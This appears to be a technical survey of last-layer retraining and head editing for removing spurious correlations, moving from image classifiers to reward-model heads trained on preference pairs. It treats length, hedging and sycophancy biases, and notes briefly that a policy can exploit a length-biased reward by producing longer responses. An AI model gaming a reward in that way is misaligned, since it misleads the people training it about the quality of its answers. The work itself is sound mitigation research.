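Most of the "free lunch" therefore comes from comparing refitting with an unusually weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by drawing examples from the smaller class more often. Training a whole network this way on CelebA or CivilComments lowers its worst-group accuracy, and refitting the last layer repaired that damage. When Hill and colleagues used no class balancing, refitting either made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy on each of the four datasets. A few combinations of balancing methods still beat every whole-network result on CelebA and CivilComments, so the particular examples in the held-out set may also matter.

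These experiments also help answer whether weighting the loss can replace discarding examples. Idrissi and colleagues had found that weighting was unreliable when a whole network trains for a long time. Hill and colleagues found that class weighting in the last layer could match the best whole-network results from class balancing. This is probably because weighting loses its influence only as the layer nears the widest-margin boundary, and training stops long before that.

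LaBonte and colleagues' version of DFR keeps all the held-out data, draws equally from each group during training, and applies a fixed penalty on large weights. It reached 87.0% on CelebA, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues got 67.7% from reweighting without a penalty. The missing penalty may have hurt the result more than the reweighting did.

### Finding rare examples without group labels

If balance is what matters, a method can do without group labels as long as it gives more weight to the right examples. Qiu and colleagues proposed automatic feature reweighting (AFR) in 2023 on this principle. It refits the last layer on all the held-out data, with the most weight on examples that the original network gets wrong. As Hill and colleagues describe it, example $i$ gets the weight

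$$\omega_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i} e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j} e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class $y_i$, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights favour mistakes. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with a probability of 0.20 counts about 20 times as much as one from the same class with a probability of 0.95. With $\gamma = 0$, only class balancing remains.

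A landbird over water is more likely than a landbird over land to have a low $\hat p_i$, so the rare groups get more weight. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) list AFR's worst-group accuracy as 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI, between one and six points below DFR.

LaBonte and colleagues took a different approach, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). It compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training and selects the held-out examples on which the two disagree most. Only these examples need class labels, and they made up less than 3% of the held-out set, in some cases as few as 20 examples. SELF then adjusts the existing last layer on them instead of fitting a new one. It reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on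 MultiNLI, close to their results for DFR.

Selecting misclassified examples instead gave a slightly better result on MultiNLI (72.2%) but only 62.7% on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that misclassified examples are often the hardest or noisiest, while selecting by disagreement picks uncertain ones. On MultiNLI, the adjusted layer sometimes could not correctly classify any of the misclassified examples it had just trained on, so the frozen features probably did not support the correct answers. Random selection also did well, with 80.5% on CivilComments and a less stable 80.2% on CelebA, so the advantage of choosing examples carefully is less certain than the averages suggest.

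A reward model could misjudge a pair because it favours longer responses and the rejected one is longer, or because the annotator chose carelessly. Weighting preference pairs by their loss would emphasise both kinds. A developer would need to inspect a sample of the heavily weighted pairs to know which kind is more common.

AFR and SELF still use some group labels to choose settings, although LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF worked with 1% of the usual number. EVaLS, a method from Ghaznavi and colleagues, does not need group labels even for this. It refits the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class. It then uses the original network's predictions to divide a separate validation set into parts in which the spurious correlation differs, and picks the settings with the best accuracy on the worst part.

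EVaLS reached 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. Ghaznavi and colleagues did not apply it to CivilComments or MultiNLI, where its division of the data barely separates the groups. In the smaller class of CivilComments, the minority group's share differed by only 0.8 percentage points between the two parts, compared with an average of 28.7 on the datasets they designed the method for.

### Entangled features in skin images

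Le and colleagues tested DFR on a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, 46% of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the 1,914 malignant images did. To create the missing group, they digitally added patches to 60 malignant images in the held-out set and 479 in the test set.

| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
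|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, where the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy before refitting. After refitting, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

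The original network was also about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so the patches did not seem to make it miss cancers. Malignant images made up only 12% of its training data. Refitting on balanced data raised accuracy in both malignant groups and lowered it in both benign groups, as class balancing alone would. The accuracies alone are therefore weak evidence that DFR corrected a reliance on patches.

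Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. DFR gave a weight of zero to 96% of features, including many that responded to patches. But it kept some features that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one.

Whether a linear layer can recover the diagnosis from a mixed feature depends on how the feature combines the lesion and patch signals. Let $c$ be 1 if the image shows a malignant lesion and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if it shows a patch and 0 otherwise. If one feature equals $c + s$ and another equals $s$, the last layer can recover $c$ by subtracting the second from the first. A feature that switches from lesion to patch behaves more like $(1-s)c + s$. This equals 1 whenever a patch is present, whether or not the lesion is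 malignant, so no weight on it can recover the diagnosis in those images. The network would need another feature that still responds to the lesion when a patch is present.

The evidence for such features in the skin classifier consists of selected examples. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate, and they do not claim the finding extends to other datasets. Even so, a reward model could have a similar problem if a feature tracked quality in short answers but responded only to length in long ones.

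### Too few examples and wrong labels

Delzer and Bender (2026) compared DFR with four other correction methods under much harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained image networks from random weights on five tasks, most in two versions with different group sizes. Apart from the follicle task, each training set had only 800 images, with eight in every minority group.

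DFR normally refits the last layer on held-out images. Delzer and Bender instead took images from the network's own training set, so that every method had the same data. They usually used eight images per group, or 32 in total. They acknowledge that reusing training images probably weakened DFR.

The table gives worst-group accuracies for the versions in which the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, and for the unmodified follicle data. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to edit training images until the network changes its prediction. A second, unbiased classifier, standing in for a human expert, then checks whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label.

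| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark opacity | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

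In most cases, the network already classified all 32 refitting images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. The follicle data had 93 images per group, and the network's initial accuracy on them was 81.6%, so there were still errors to learn from. Eight photographs are also too few to represent blond men in general. Kirichenko and colleagues had 182 new images per group for the same task.

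Delzer and Bender suggest that DFR may also have failed on the squares because simple properties such as brightness might be easier to separate in earlier layers, in which case changing only the last layer would not be enough. Their own results are evidence against this, because CFKD also changed only the last layer of the same network and reached 88.3%. The frozen features evidently contained enough information about the square, but DFR lacked the data to use it. CFKD had considerable help from its generator and its unbiased classifier, so the comparison is better evidence about the backbone than about which method a developer should choose.

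Choosing settings was also difficult because the validation sets contained only two images from each minority group. Accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so random differences between two images could decide which version of a network the researchers kept.

All of these DFR results used correct group labels. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which maps the image regions behind each prediction and groups similar maps together. They could not obtain usable labels in four of the nine dataset versions, even after extensive tuning and manual inspection. On the blond-hair task, the groups followed background colour instead of gender. On one version of the tissue task, they followed a black bar that appeared in a few images.

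The smiling task shows how wrong group labels affect the refitting data. SpRAy assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. In a set balanced with these labels, about 10% of unsmiling faces and 71% of smiling faces would have an opaque watermark, so the watermark would still predict whether a person is smiling. DFR's worst-group accuracy on this task was 18.8% with SpRAy labels and 34.1% with correct ones.

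### Several shortcuts at once

Balancing data for one spurious feature can leave another untouched. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this with images made of two halves. The top half showed an object that determined the label, and the bottom half showed a digit or an item of clothing, in red or green. The type of bottom image matched the label 75% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the colour matched it.

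Ghaznavi and colleagues gave DFR labels for the type of bottom image but not for its colour. The refitting data were balanced for type, but colour still predicted the label, so the new last layer could keep using it. At a colour correlation of 95%, they report that performance dropped by 34.55% compared with DFR using labels for both features. EVaLS, which used no group labels, did better than DFR with partial labels, and its advantage grew as the colour correlation got stronger. Examples that go against the colour correlation tend to have a high loss even if their colour is unlabelled.

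The effect was much weaker on UrbanCars, a dataset of two vehicle types where both the background and a second object in the image predict the type. Ghaznavi and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 18.7% for ordinary training, 79.6% for DFR, 80.2% for AFR and 83.2% for SELF. AFR and SELF, which refit without group labels, beat DFR by only 0.6 and 3.6 points.

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, studied UrbanCars with a frozen backbone from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A linear layer fitted to the biased training data was 81.2% accurate overall, but 38.7% accurate in the worst group where both shortcuts were misleading.

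Mertia and colleagues then tried methods that use a language model to predict the spurious features, find the corresponding directions in CLIP's feature space, and suppress them before fitting the last layer. One of these, PRISM, reduced accuracy in that worst group to 3.2%, and a simpler version reached 11.3%. The language model could predict that some vehicles appear on certain backgrounds, but it had little basis for predicting the second object, which the dataset's creators had pasted in. Even when they supplied the correct descriptions of both shortcuts, the two methods reached only 17.7% and 21.0%.

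Mertia and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap. The directions for background and object had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions. Removing one leaves about 81% of the other's length, so the classifier can still use it. Suppressing several directions can also remove information about the vehicle. This seems to have happened here, since PRISM's overall accuracy fell to 67.9% even with the correct descriptions. Removing a direction from a reward head carries the same risk, and correcting one bias in a reward could similarly move a policy towards another bias.

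One method looks for pairs of images that have similar features but belong to different classes. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of such pairs shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all cross-class pairs. The method learns a matrix that pushes these pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together, then fits a linear layer to the transformed features. It needs no shortcut labels. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 81.2%, and overall accuracy to 90.6%.

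A matrix followed by a linear layer is still a linear function, apart from any rescaling of each image's features. CLIP's features therefore already contained the information a last layer needed to do well in every group, but ordinary fitting on biased data did not find the weights to use it. The main comparison has no DFR result with labels for both shortcuts, so it is unclear how much of the gain balanced data alone would provide. The worst group also appears to be small, since single-run accuracies change in steps of about 1.6 points, which is one image in a group of about 62.

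### When last-layer retraining should work

The frozen features must contain the core property in a form a linear layer can use in every group. Features encoding answer quality only in short responses would not be enough. Since a single failed refit is inconclusive, a developer should fit a last layer on as much balanced data as possible, with edited examples if necessary, and test each group separately on new data.

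The refitting data need not be exactly balanced, but it must weaken every important link between a spurious feature and the label. This gets harder with each extra feature, because the number of groups multiplies. With three two-valued features, each of which can align or conflict with the label, preference pairs fall into eight groups, some of which may be almost empty. When nobody knows all the spurious features, high loss or model disagreement can help find rare examples, provided that labelling mistakes do not dominate the selection.

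Last-layer retraining needs enough rare-group examples held out from the backbone's training. These studies do not establish a minimum, which will depend on the task and the number of features. A separate validation set also needs enough rare-group examples to show whether a setting's good result is due to chance.

Label errors do the most damage in rare groups. If 1% of a majority group's examples are mislabelled as members of a small group, they can outnumber its true members, and balancing then gives this mostly mislabelled group as much weight as the whole majority group. When labelling time is limited, it is therefore better to check by hand every example assigned to the rare groups than to check a random sample.

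If the data are the problem, more or better examples can help without changing the backbone. If the backbone lacks the core feature, or has entangled it with a spurious one so that no linear layer can separate them, the developer has to retrain earlier layers or choose a different backbone.

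## The mathematics of refitting a reward head on preference pairs

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs some changes before it can work on preference pairs. A classifier's last layer scores one example at a time and compares the score with a threshold, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between a reward head's scores for two responses.

### From single examples to differences

Let $h^+$ be the frozen features of the chosen response and $h^-$ those of the rejected one. The score gap is $w \cdot \Delta h$, where $\Delta h = h^+ - h^-$, and the average Bradley–Terry loss over $n$ pairs is

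$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot \Delta h_i}\right)$$

This is the logistic regression on feature differences that Sun and colleagues described. Every example has the same label because $\Delta h$ is always the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, so the regression must have no intercept. With an intercept, a standard program could bring the loss close to zero by making the intercept very large, without fitting $w$ to the preferences.

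DFR's rescaling step can safely subtract the average from the features of single responses, because the average cancels in $\Delta h$. If the step instead subtracts the average from $\Delta h$ itself, the best head has all its weights at zero, because the gradient of the loss at $w = 0$ is minus half the average of $\Delta h$, which is now zero.

Anything that both responses share also cancels. If a feature vector is the sum of a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that depends on the response, the prompt part drops out. The topic of a question therefore can't by itself make a reward head misrank responses, the way water in a photograph can make a Waterbirds classifier mislabel a bird. The topic can still matter in combination with features of the response, for instance if a feature tracks length only on programming questions. Because the prompt part cancels, comparisons determine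 a reward only up to an added term that depends on the prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. This ambiguity has no effect on best-of-N or on the optimal policy under a KL penalty, since both depend only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

The size of the weights matters more in a reward head than in a classifier. Doubling all the weights and the intercept of a classifier leaves its predicted classes unchanged, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling a reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty $\beta$. DFR's penalty shrinks the weights, so a refitted head might change a policy less simply because its scores are closer together. A fair comparison of policies trained with the old and new heads therefore requires first matching the spread of the scores or retuning $\beta$.

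### Balancing aligned and conflicting pairs

Let $\Delta s$ be the spurious feature of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that aligned pairs have $\Delta s > 0$ and conflicting pairs have $\Delta s < 0$. With these two groups, DFR takes this form:

1. Set aside preference pairs that the backbone has not trained on. Split them by prompt into a refitting set and a validation set.
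2. Run both responses of each pair through the frozen backbone and compute $\Delta h$. Rescale each feature, but do not subtract the average of $\Delta h$.
3. Measure $\Delta s$ for each pair and sort the pairs into bins by its absolute size.
4. Within each bin, randomly discard pairs from the larger group until there are as many aligned pairs as conflicting ones.
5. Minimise $L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$ on the remaining pairs, without an intercept.
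6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new random draws and average the weights. Choose the $\lambda$ that gives the best accuracy in the worse of the two groups on the validation set.

The penalty is at least as important here as for images, since a large language model computes several thousand features.

The bins in step 3 are for continuous features such as length. Suppose the chosen response is 200 words longer in a typical aligned pair and 50 words shorter in a typical conflicting pair. With equal numbers of both, chosen responses are still 75 words longer on average, so length still predicts the choice. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, a paper on training a Chinese chatbot, by balancing the pairs separately within each range of length differences. They note that narrower ranges remove more of the bias. Narrower ranges also discard more data, and there may be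 no conflicting pairs at large differences.

A threshold is often enough to build a test set. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 conflicting pairs from a public chatbot comparison site. In each pair, the human voter preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

Another option is to keep all the pairs and account for length in the fit. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French chatbot comparison site, adds the difference in each presentation feature to the Bradley–Terry formula as an extra term. For a reward head, this would give

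$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta h + \gamma\, \Delta s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. After fitting, the developer would drop the $\gamma$ term and score responses with $w$ alone. The difficulty is that the frozen features usually encode length already. The fit can then put the effect of length in either $w$ or $\gamma$, and the data do not determine the split. A penalty on $w$ but not on $\gamma$ favours putting it in $\gamma$.

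### A constructed example

Suppose the backbone computes only quality and length, and the two responses in a pair always differ by exactly one unit in each. The chosen response is the better one in 80% of pairs and the longer one in 90%, independently. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 pairs, the annotators' choices are:

| | Chose the longer response | Chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
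| Chose the better response | 72 | 8 |
| Chose the worse response | 18 | 2 |

In 74 of these pairs, one response is both better and longer, and annotators chose it 72 times and rejected it twice. The fitted score gap for such pairs is $w_q + w_l = \ln(72/2)$, where $w_q$ is the weight on quality and $w_l$ the weight on length. In the other 26 pairs, the better response is shorter, and annotators chose it 8 times and rejected it 18 times, so $w_q - w_l = \ln(8/18)$. Solving the two equations gives

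$$w_q = \ln 4 \approx 1.39, \qquad w_l = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$$

A longer, worse response therefore scores 0.81 higher than a shorter, better one. The head ranks every aligned pair correctly and every conflicting pair incorrectly, so its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports the two accuracies separately because a length-biased model easily does well when the chosen response is longer.

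The head correctly predicts what the annotators tend to choose. When the better response was shorter, they chose the longer one in 18 of 26 cases. More pairs of the same kind would give the same weights.

To balance 1,000 pairs on length, the developer keeps all 100 conflicting pairs and a random 100 of the 900 aligned ones. The better response is the chosen one in 80% of the pairs in each group. Refitting on this balanced set gives weights of 1.39 and 0, and accuracy is 80% in both groups. Accuracy on the original mixture falls from 90% to 80%, much as average accuracy fell when Kirichenko and colleagues refitted image classifiers.

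Real preference data are less lopsided. *RRM* (2024) examines training data in which about 60% of chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer response agreed with the label in 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs across three datasets. If the 90% in the example were 60%, the weight on length would be 0.41, and the better response would win despite being one unit shorter. But it would lose to a response four units longer, because $4 \times 0.41$ exceeds 1.39. A policy in training can produce such responses even if the preference data contain none.

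### Why balancing can leave some reliance on length

Balancing on length removed the whole length weight only because quality was equally common in aligned and conflicting pairs. Suppose instead that the chosen response is better in 70% of aligned pairs and 90% of conflicting ones. This is a natural pattern if annotators like long answers and pick a short one mainly when it is clearly better. In a balanced set of 100 pairs, their choices are:

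| | Chose the longer response | Chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better response | 35 | 45 |
| Chose the worse response | 15 | 5 |

Now $w_q + w_l = \ln(35/5)$ and $w_q - w_l = \ln(45/15)$, so $w_q \approx 1.52$ and $w_l \approx 0.42$. Length alone no longer predicts the choice, but it helps explain the cases where annotators chose the worse response, which was the longer one in 15 of those 20 pairs. A head that used only quality would be most wrong on these pairs, so they affect the loss most, and a positive weight on length reduces it.

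In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of spurious reliance. One is a non-zero average of $\Delta s$, which balancing removes. The other, which they call leakage, is a correlation between the spurious and core differences. Here the average length difference is zero, but the average product of the quality and length differences is $-0.2$. Both sources are properties of the data distribution, so they persist with unlimited data.

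In this two-feature setting, the effect of balancing has an exact form. If the data contain $N_a$ aligned and $N_c$ conflicting pairs, discarding the surplus lowers $w_q + w_l$ by $\ln(N_a/N_c)$ and raises $w_q - w_l$ by the same amount. The weight on quality therefore stays the same, and the weight on length becomes

$$w_l^{\text{balanced}} = w_l - \ln\frac{N_a}{N_c}$$

In the first example, this is $\ln 9 - \ln 9 = 0$, but the terms cancel exactly only because the example assumes that the better response was the longer one in 74% of the pairs annotators saw. If annotators with the same tastes saw pairs in which the better response was longer only half the time, about 83% of the pairs would be aligned. Balancing would then subtract 1.60 from 2.20 and leave a length weight of 0.59. Some reliance on length probably remains in most cases.

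A developer could remove the length weight by keeping fewer aligned pairs than conflicting ones. In the example with weights of 1.52 and 0.42, about 40 aligned pairs for every 60 conflicting ones would bring it to zero. Finding this ratio requires a separate test, such as one using pairs of responses with the same content but different lengths.

Such pairs can also go into the training data as *ties*. Moya and colleagues use pairs that are equal in quality but differ in a spurious feature, and label each response the winner with probability one half. The loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so each tie pulls the length weight towards zero. With one tie for every preference pair, the length weight in the example falls from 0.42 to 0.15.

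*A Long Way to Go* shows that balancing can fail in practice, although Singhal and colleagues retrained the whole reward model instead of only its head. They balanced three datasets in bins of 10 tokens and measured the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT, a set of long-form answers to questions, and from 0.55 to −0.09 on technical answers from Stack Exchange. On RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

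Leakage could explain the result on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest another cause, that reward models rely too much on a few easy examples in which length predicts the label. Balancing also lowered accuracy on all three datasets, to 52.6% on WebGPT, where always choosing the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time. Some loss is expected when length is no longer a useful cue and the training set is smaller, but an accuracy so close to chance suggests that the WebGPT reward model had learned little about quality.

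### When is length spurious?

The example treats length as spurious by assumption, but real preference data do not show why annotators chose the longer answers.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. Suppose longer answers are better only because they include more of the necessary steps. Length then counts as relevant if the list contains only correctness and length, but becomes spurious if completeness is added. They add that preference data alone can't fully settle whether length is spurious, because length can be a sign of several things at once.

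In this case, the effect of balancing depends on the backbone. If the backbone computes completeness separately from length, the refitted head can put weight on completeness, provided that completeness still varies among responses of similar length. If the features reflect completeness only through length, balancing removes useful information and makes the reward worse by the annotators' standard.

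If annotators simply enjoy long answers, the original weight of 2.20 describes their preference accurately, and removing it replaces their judgement with the developer's. That may be reasonable if, for example, the annotators were skimming answers that users will have to read in full, but the developer needs a justification from outside the preference data.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ask that length make no difference to the reward when correctness stays the same, not that the reward be unrelated to length overall. These two targets can conflict. In the first constructed example, the better response is longer in 74% of pairs, so a head that scores only quality also scores the longer response higher in 74% of pairs. Forcing that figure down to 50% would mean scoring some better responses below worse ones.

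### Projection and head editing

Head editing changes the weights by a formula. Let $p$ be a vector of length one that points in the direction of the bias in feature space. Projection removes that direction from the features, replacing $h$ with $(I - pp^\top)h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The new score is

$$w \cdot (I - pp^\top)h = w \cdot h - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h) = \big((I - pp^\top)w\big) \cdot h$$

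so removing $p$ from every response's features gives exactly the same scores as removing it once from the head. In the egg example, the weights on correctness and length were 2 and 1. With $p = (0, 1)$, the edited weights are 2 and 0.

Fein and colleagues apply the projection to the features, while *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the directions from the head. Both methods include a strength $\alpha$, and with the same directions and strength they produce the same scores. For a direction $p$, the edited head is $w - \alpha(w \cdot p)p$. At $\alpha = 1$ the direction no longer affects the score, and above 1 its effect reverses.

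The equivalence holds only if a single linear map turns $h$ into the score. Many language models rescale the feature vector just before the last layer, so $p$ must be computed from the rescaled features. If the reward model ends in a small network with a non-linear layer, removing $p$ from $h$ is the same as editing the first layer of that network, and changing the final weights generally can't reproduce that edit.

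The result also depends on a good estimate of $p$. Fein and colleagues take the average features of verbose correct answers, subtract those of concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to unit norm. Suppose the verbose answers had also been correct more often, and the estimate were $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. The weights in the egg example would become 0.8 and −0.6. A correct answer three units long would then score −1.0, below the −0.6 for a wrong answer one unit long. The edit would have weakened the reward for correctness and introduced a bias against length.

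Refitting therefore needs preference labels, a measurement of the spurious feature, and enough conflicting pairs, while projection needs examples that differ in the bias and as little else as possible. These examples don't need preference labels, but Liu, Bo and colleagues estimate their directions from pairs in which the reward model scored a flawed response above a good one, so their method still requires knowing which response is good.

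If the length direction is accurate, projecting it out can remove the length weight that remains after balancing. This would change the weights of 1.52 on quality and 0.42 on length to 1.52 and 0. But projection can't add weight to a feature that the original head ignored. If ordinary training had produced weights of 0 on quality and 1 on length, projecting out length would give every response the same score, while refitting on balanced pairs could still learn a weight on quality.

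## Reward models with only the head changed, tested on fixed response pairs

Three of the five methods described here edit a reward model's existing head or remove directions from the features it receives. A fourth trains a new head on a frozen language model without balancing groups, and a fifth suppresses individual neurons, mostly in early layers. None refits the head of a large reward model on balanced preference pairs, which would be the closest equivalent of Deep Feature Reweighting. The results are therefore indirect evidence about last-layer retraining, but they can still show whether a frozen backbone contains the information a less biased head would need.

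### Training a new head on frozen features

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built reward models on chat models of two to nine billion parameters without changing the chat models' weights. They took features from an intermediate layer and decomposed them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They counted how often each direction was active in preferred and in rejected responses, and kept the 128 directions most typical of each. A small network with one hidden layer then computed a score from the inner products of a response's features with these 256 directions.

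Training changed only this network, which has about 130,000 parameters. The four fine-tuned reward models in the comparison had 39 million to 108 million trainable parameters. With 1,000 labelled examples per task and a nine-billion-parameter backbone, SparseRM was the most accurate of the five at judging truthfulness, and it beat most of the others on two safety datasets.

A frozen language model can therefore supply enough information for these narrow tasks, much as an ImageNet backbone did well on Waterbirds with only a new last layer. The small training set gives SparseRM an advantage in this comparison, because 1,000 examples are few for fine-tuning tens of millions of parameters. The result is also weak evidence for refitting a linear last layer, since SparseRM takes its features from an earlier layer and uses a non-linear head.

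The method has no safeguard against spurious features. If the preferred responses among the 1,000 examples are usually longer, it will probably keep a direction that is active in long responses.

### Length in maths answers

Fein and colleagues tested projection on five reward models. For a linear head, projection gives the same scores as editing the head. Three of the models are from the Skywork family, one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is an older model built on DeBERTa. For the length tests, they used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a maths solution can be correct whether it is short or long.

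A language model wrote three answers to each question: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). The length direction comes from the verbose and concise correct answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after |
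|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came almost entirely from length. Projection closed the gap between the model's two accuracies but left both slightly below chance, because projection can't add a weight on correctness that the original head lacked.

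The four newer reward models had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the preference for long answers. Projection reduced the gap from 25 points to about 6 for AllenAI-Llama, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. Some of the penalty for verbose answers may have been justified, because a rewrite almost three times as long as the original can introduce mistakes or padding.

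The researchers then applied the direction from the maths answers to RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. In DeBERTa, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In AllenAI-Llama, it rose from 0.369 to 0.441, and accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues expected the correlation to rise in models that had been penalising long answers. But AllenAI-Llama's rewards already increased with length on RewardBench 2, so the correction may have made a real bias worse. The correlation can't show whether it did, because it doesn't control for answer quality and it pools answers to different prompts.

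Pooling matters because a reward model only has to compare responses to the same prompt. Some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high rewards, which creates a pooled correlation between length and reward that doesn't affect these comparisons. Fein and colleagues measured the pooled and within-prompt correlations on 512 open-ended prompts with 64 responses each. An existing correction, which estimates the overall relation between length and reward and subtracts it, lowered the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. However, it raised the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.12, while projection lowered it to 0.04.

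For these prompts, they estimated a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to 293 other prompts instead of reusing the one from maths. Long and short responses to an open-ended prompt may also differ in quality, so this direction could partly represent quality, which the reward should keep.

### Hedged answers

To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues compared a direct answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In their view, a reward model that is accurate on the subject should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

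All five reward models penalised hedging. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After projection, hedging changed accuracy by less than four points in every model.

The corrected scores are still far from ideal. Ideally, the reward model would score the direct version above the hedged one in 100% of the cases where it could pick out the correct answer and in 0% of the cases where it could not. Averaged over four sets of questions, Skywork-Llama's figures were 98% and 94% before projection, and 65% and 39% after. Its scores now depended more on whether the model was right, but it scored the hedged version higher in about a third of the cases where a direct answer was justified.

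In a related test, completely removing the confidence directions helped one reward model but hurt another. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, then measured the correlation between the level the reward model scored highest and whether it had picked the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen 8B, complete removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama, the correlation was 0.35 both before removal and with removal at half strength, but fell to 0.13 at full strength. In that model, the directions evidently also contained useful information about correctness. Developers need labelled answers to find out whether complete removal helps or hurts their model.

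Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction, and by the same amount with several corrections combined. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, using a five-point margin. Accuracy does not measure the size of the score gaps. Removing the position directions from Skywork-Qwen 8B left its accuracy almost unchanged at 85.3% but reduced the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 10.7 to 6.9, so comparing policies would require retuning the KL penalty.

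### Agreement with the user and model style

Fein and colleagues divide biases into those that a linear correction can reduce and those that resist it. They put length, hedging and position (where the correct option appears in a list of choices) in the first class. On maths questions, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. Skywork-Llama's spread stayed at about 7.6, and projection gave significant reductions in only three of the five models, so a linear correction may not reduce a bias in the first class for every model.

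Sycophancy is their main example of a resistant bias. They added a user's suggested answer to each question and looked at cases where the reward model had picked the correct answer without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models picked the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

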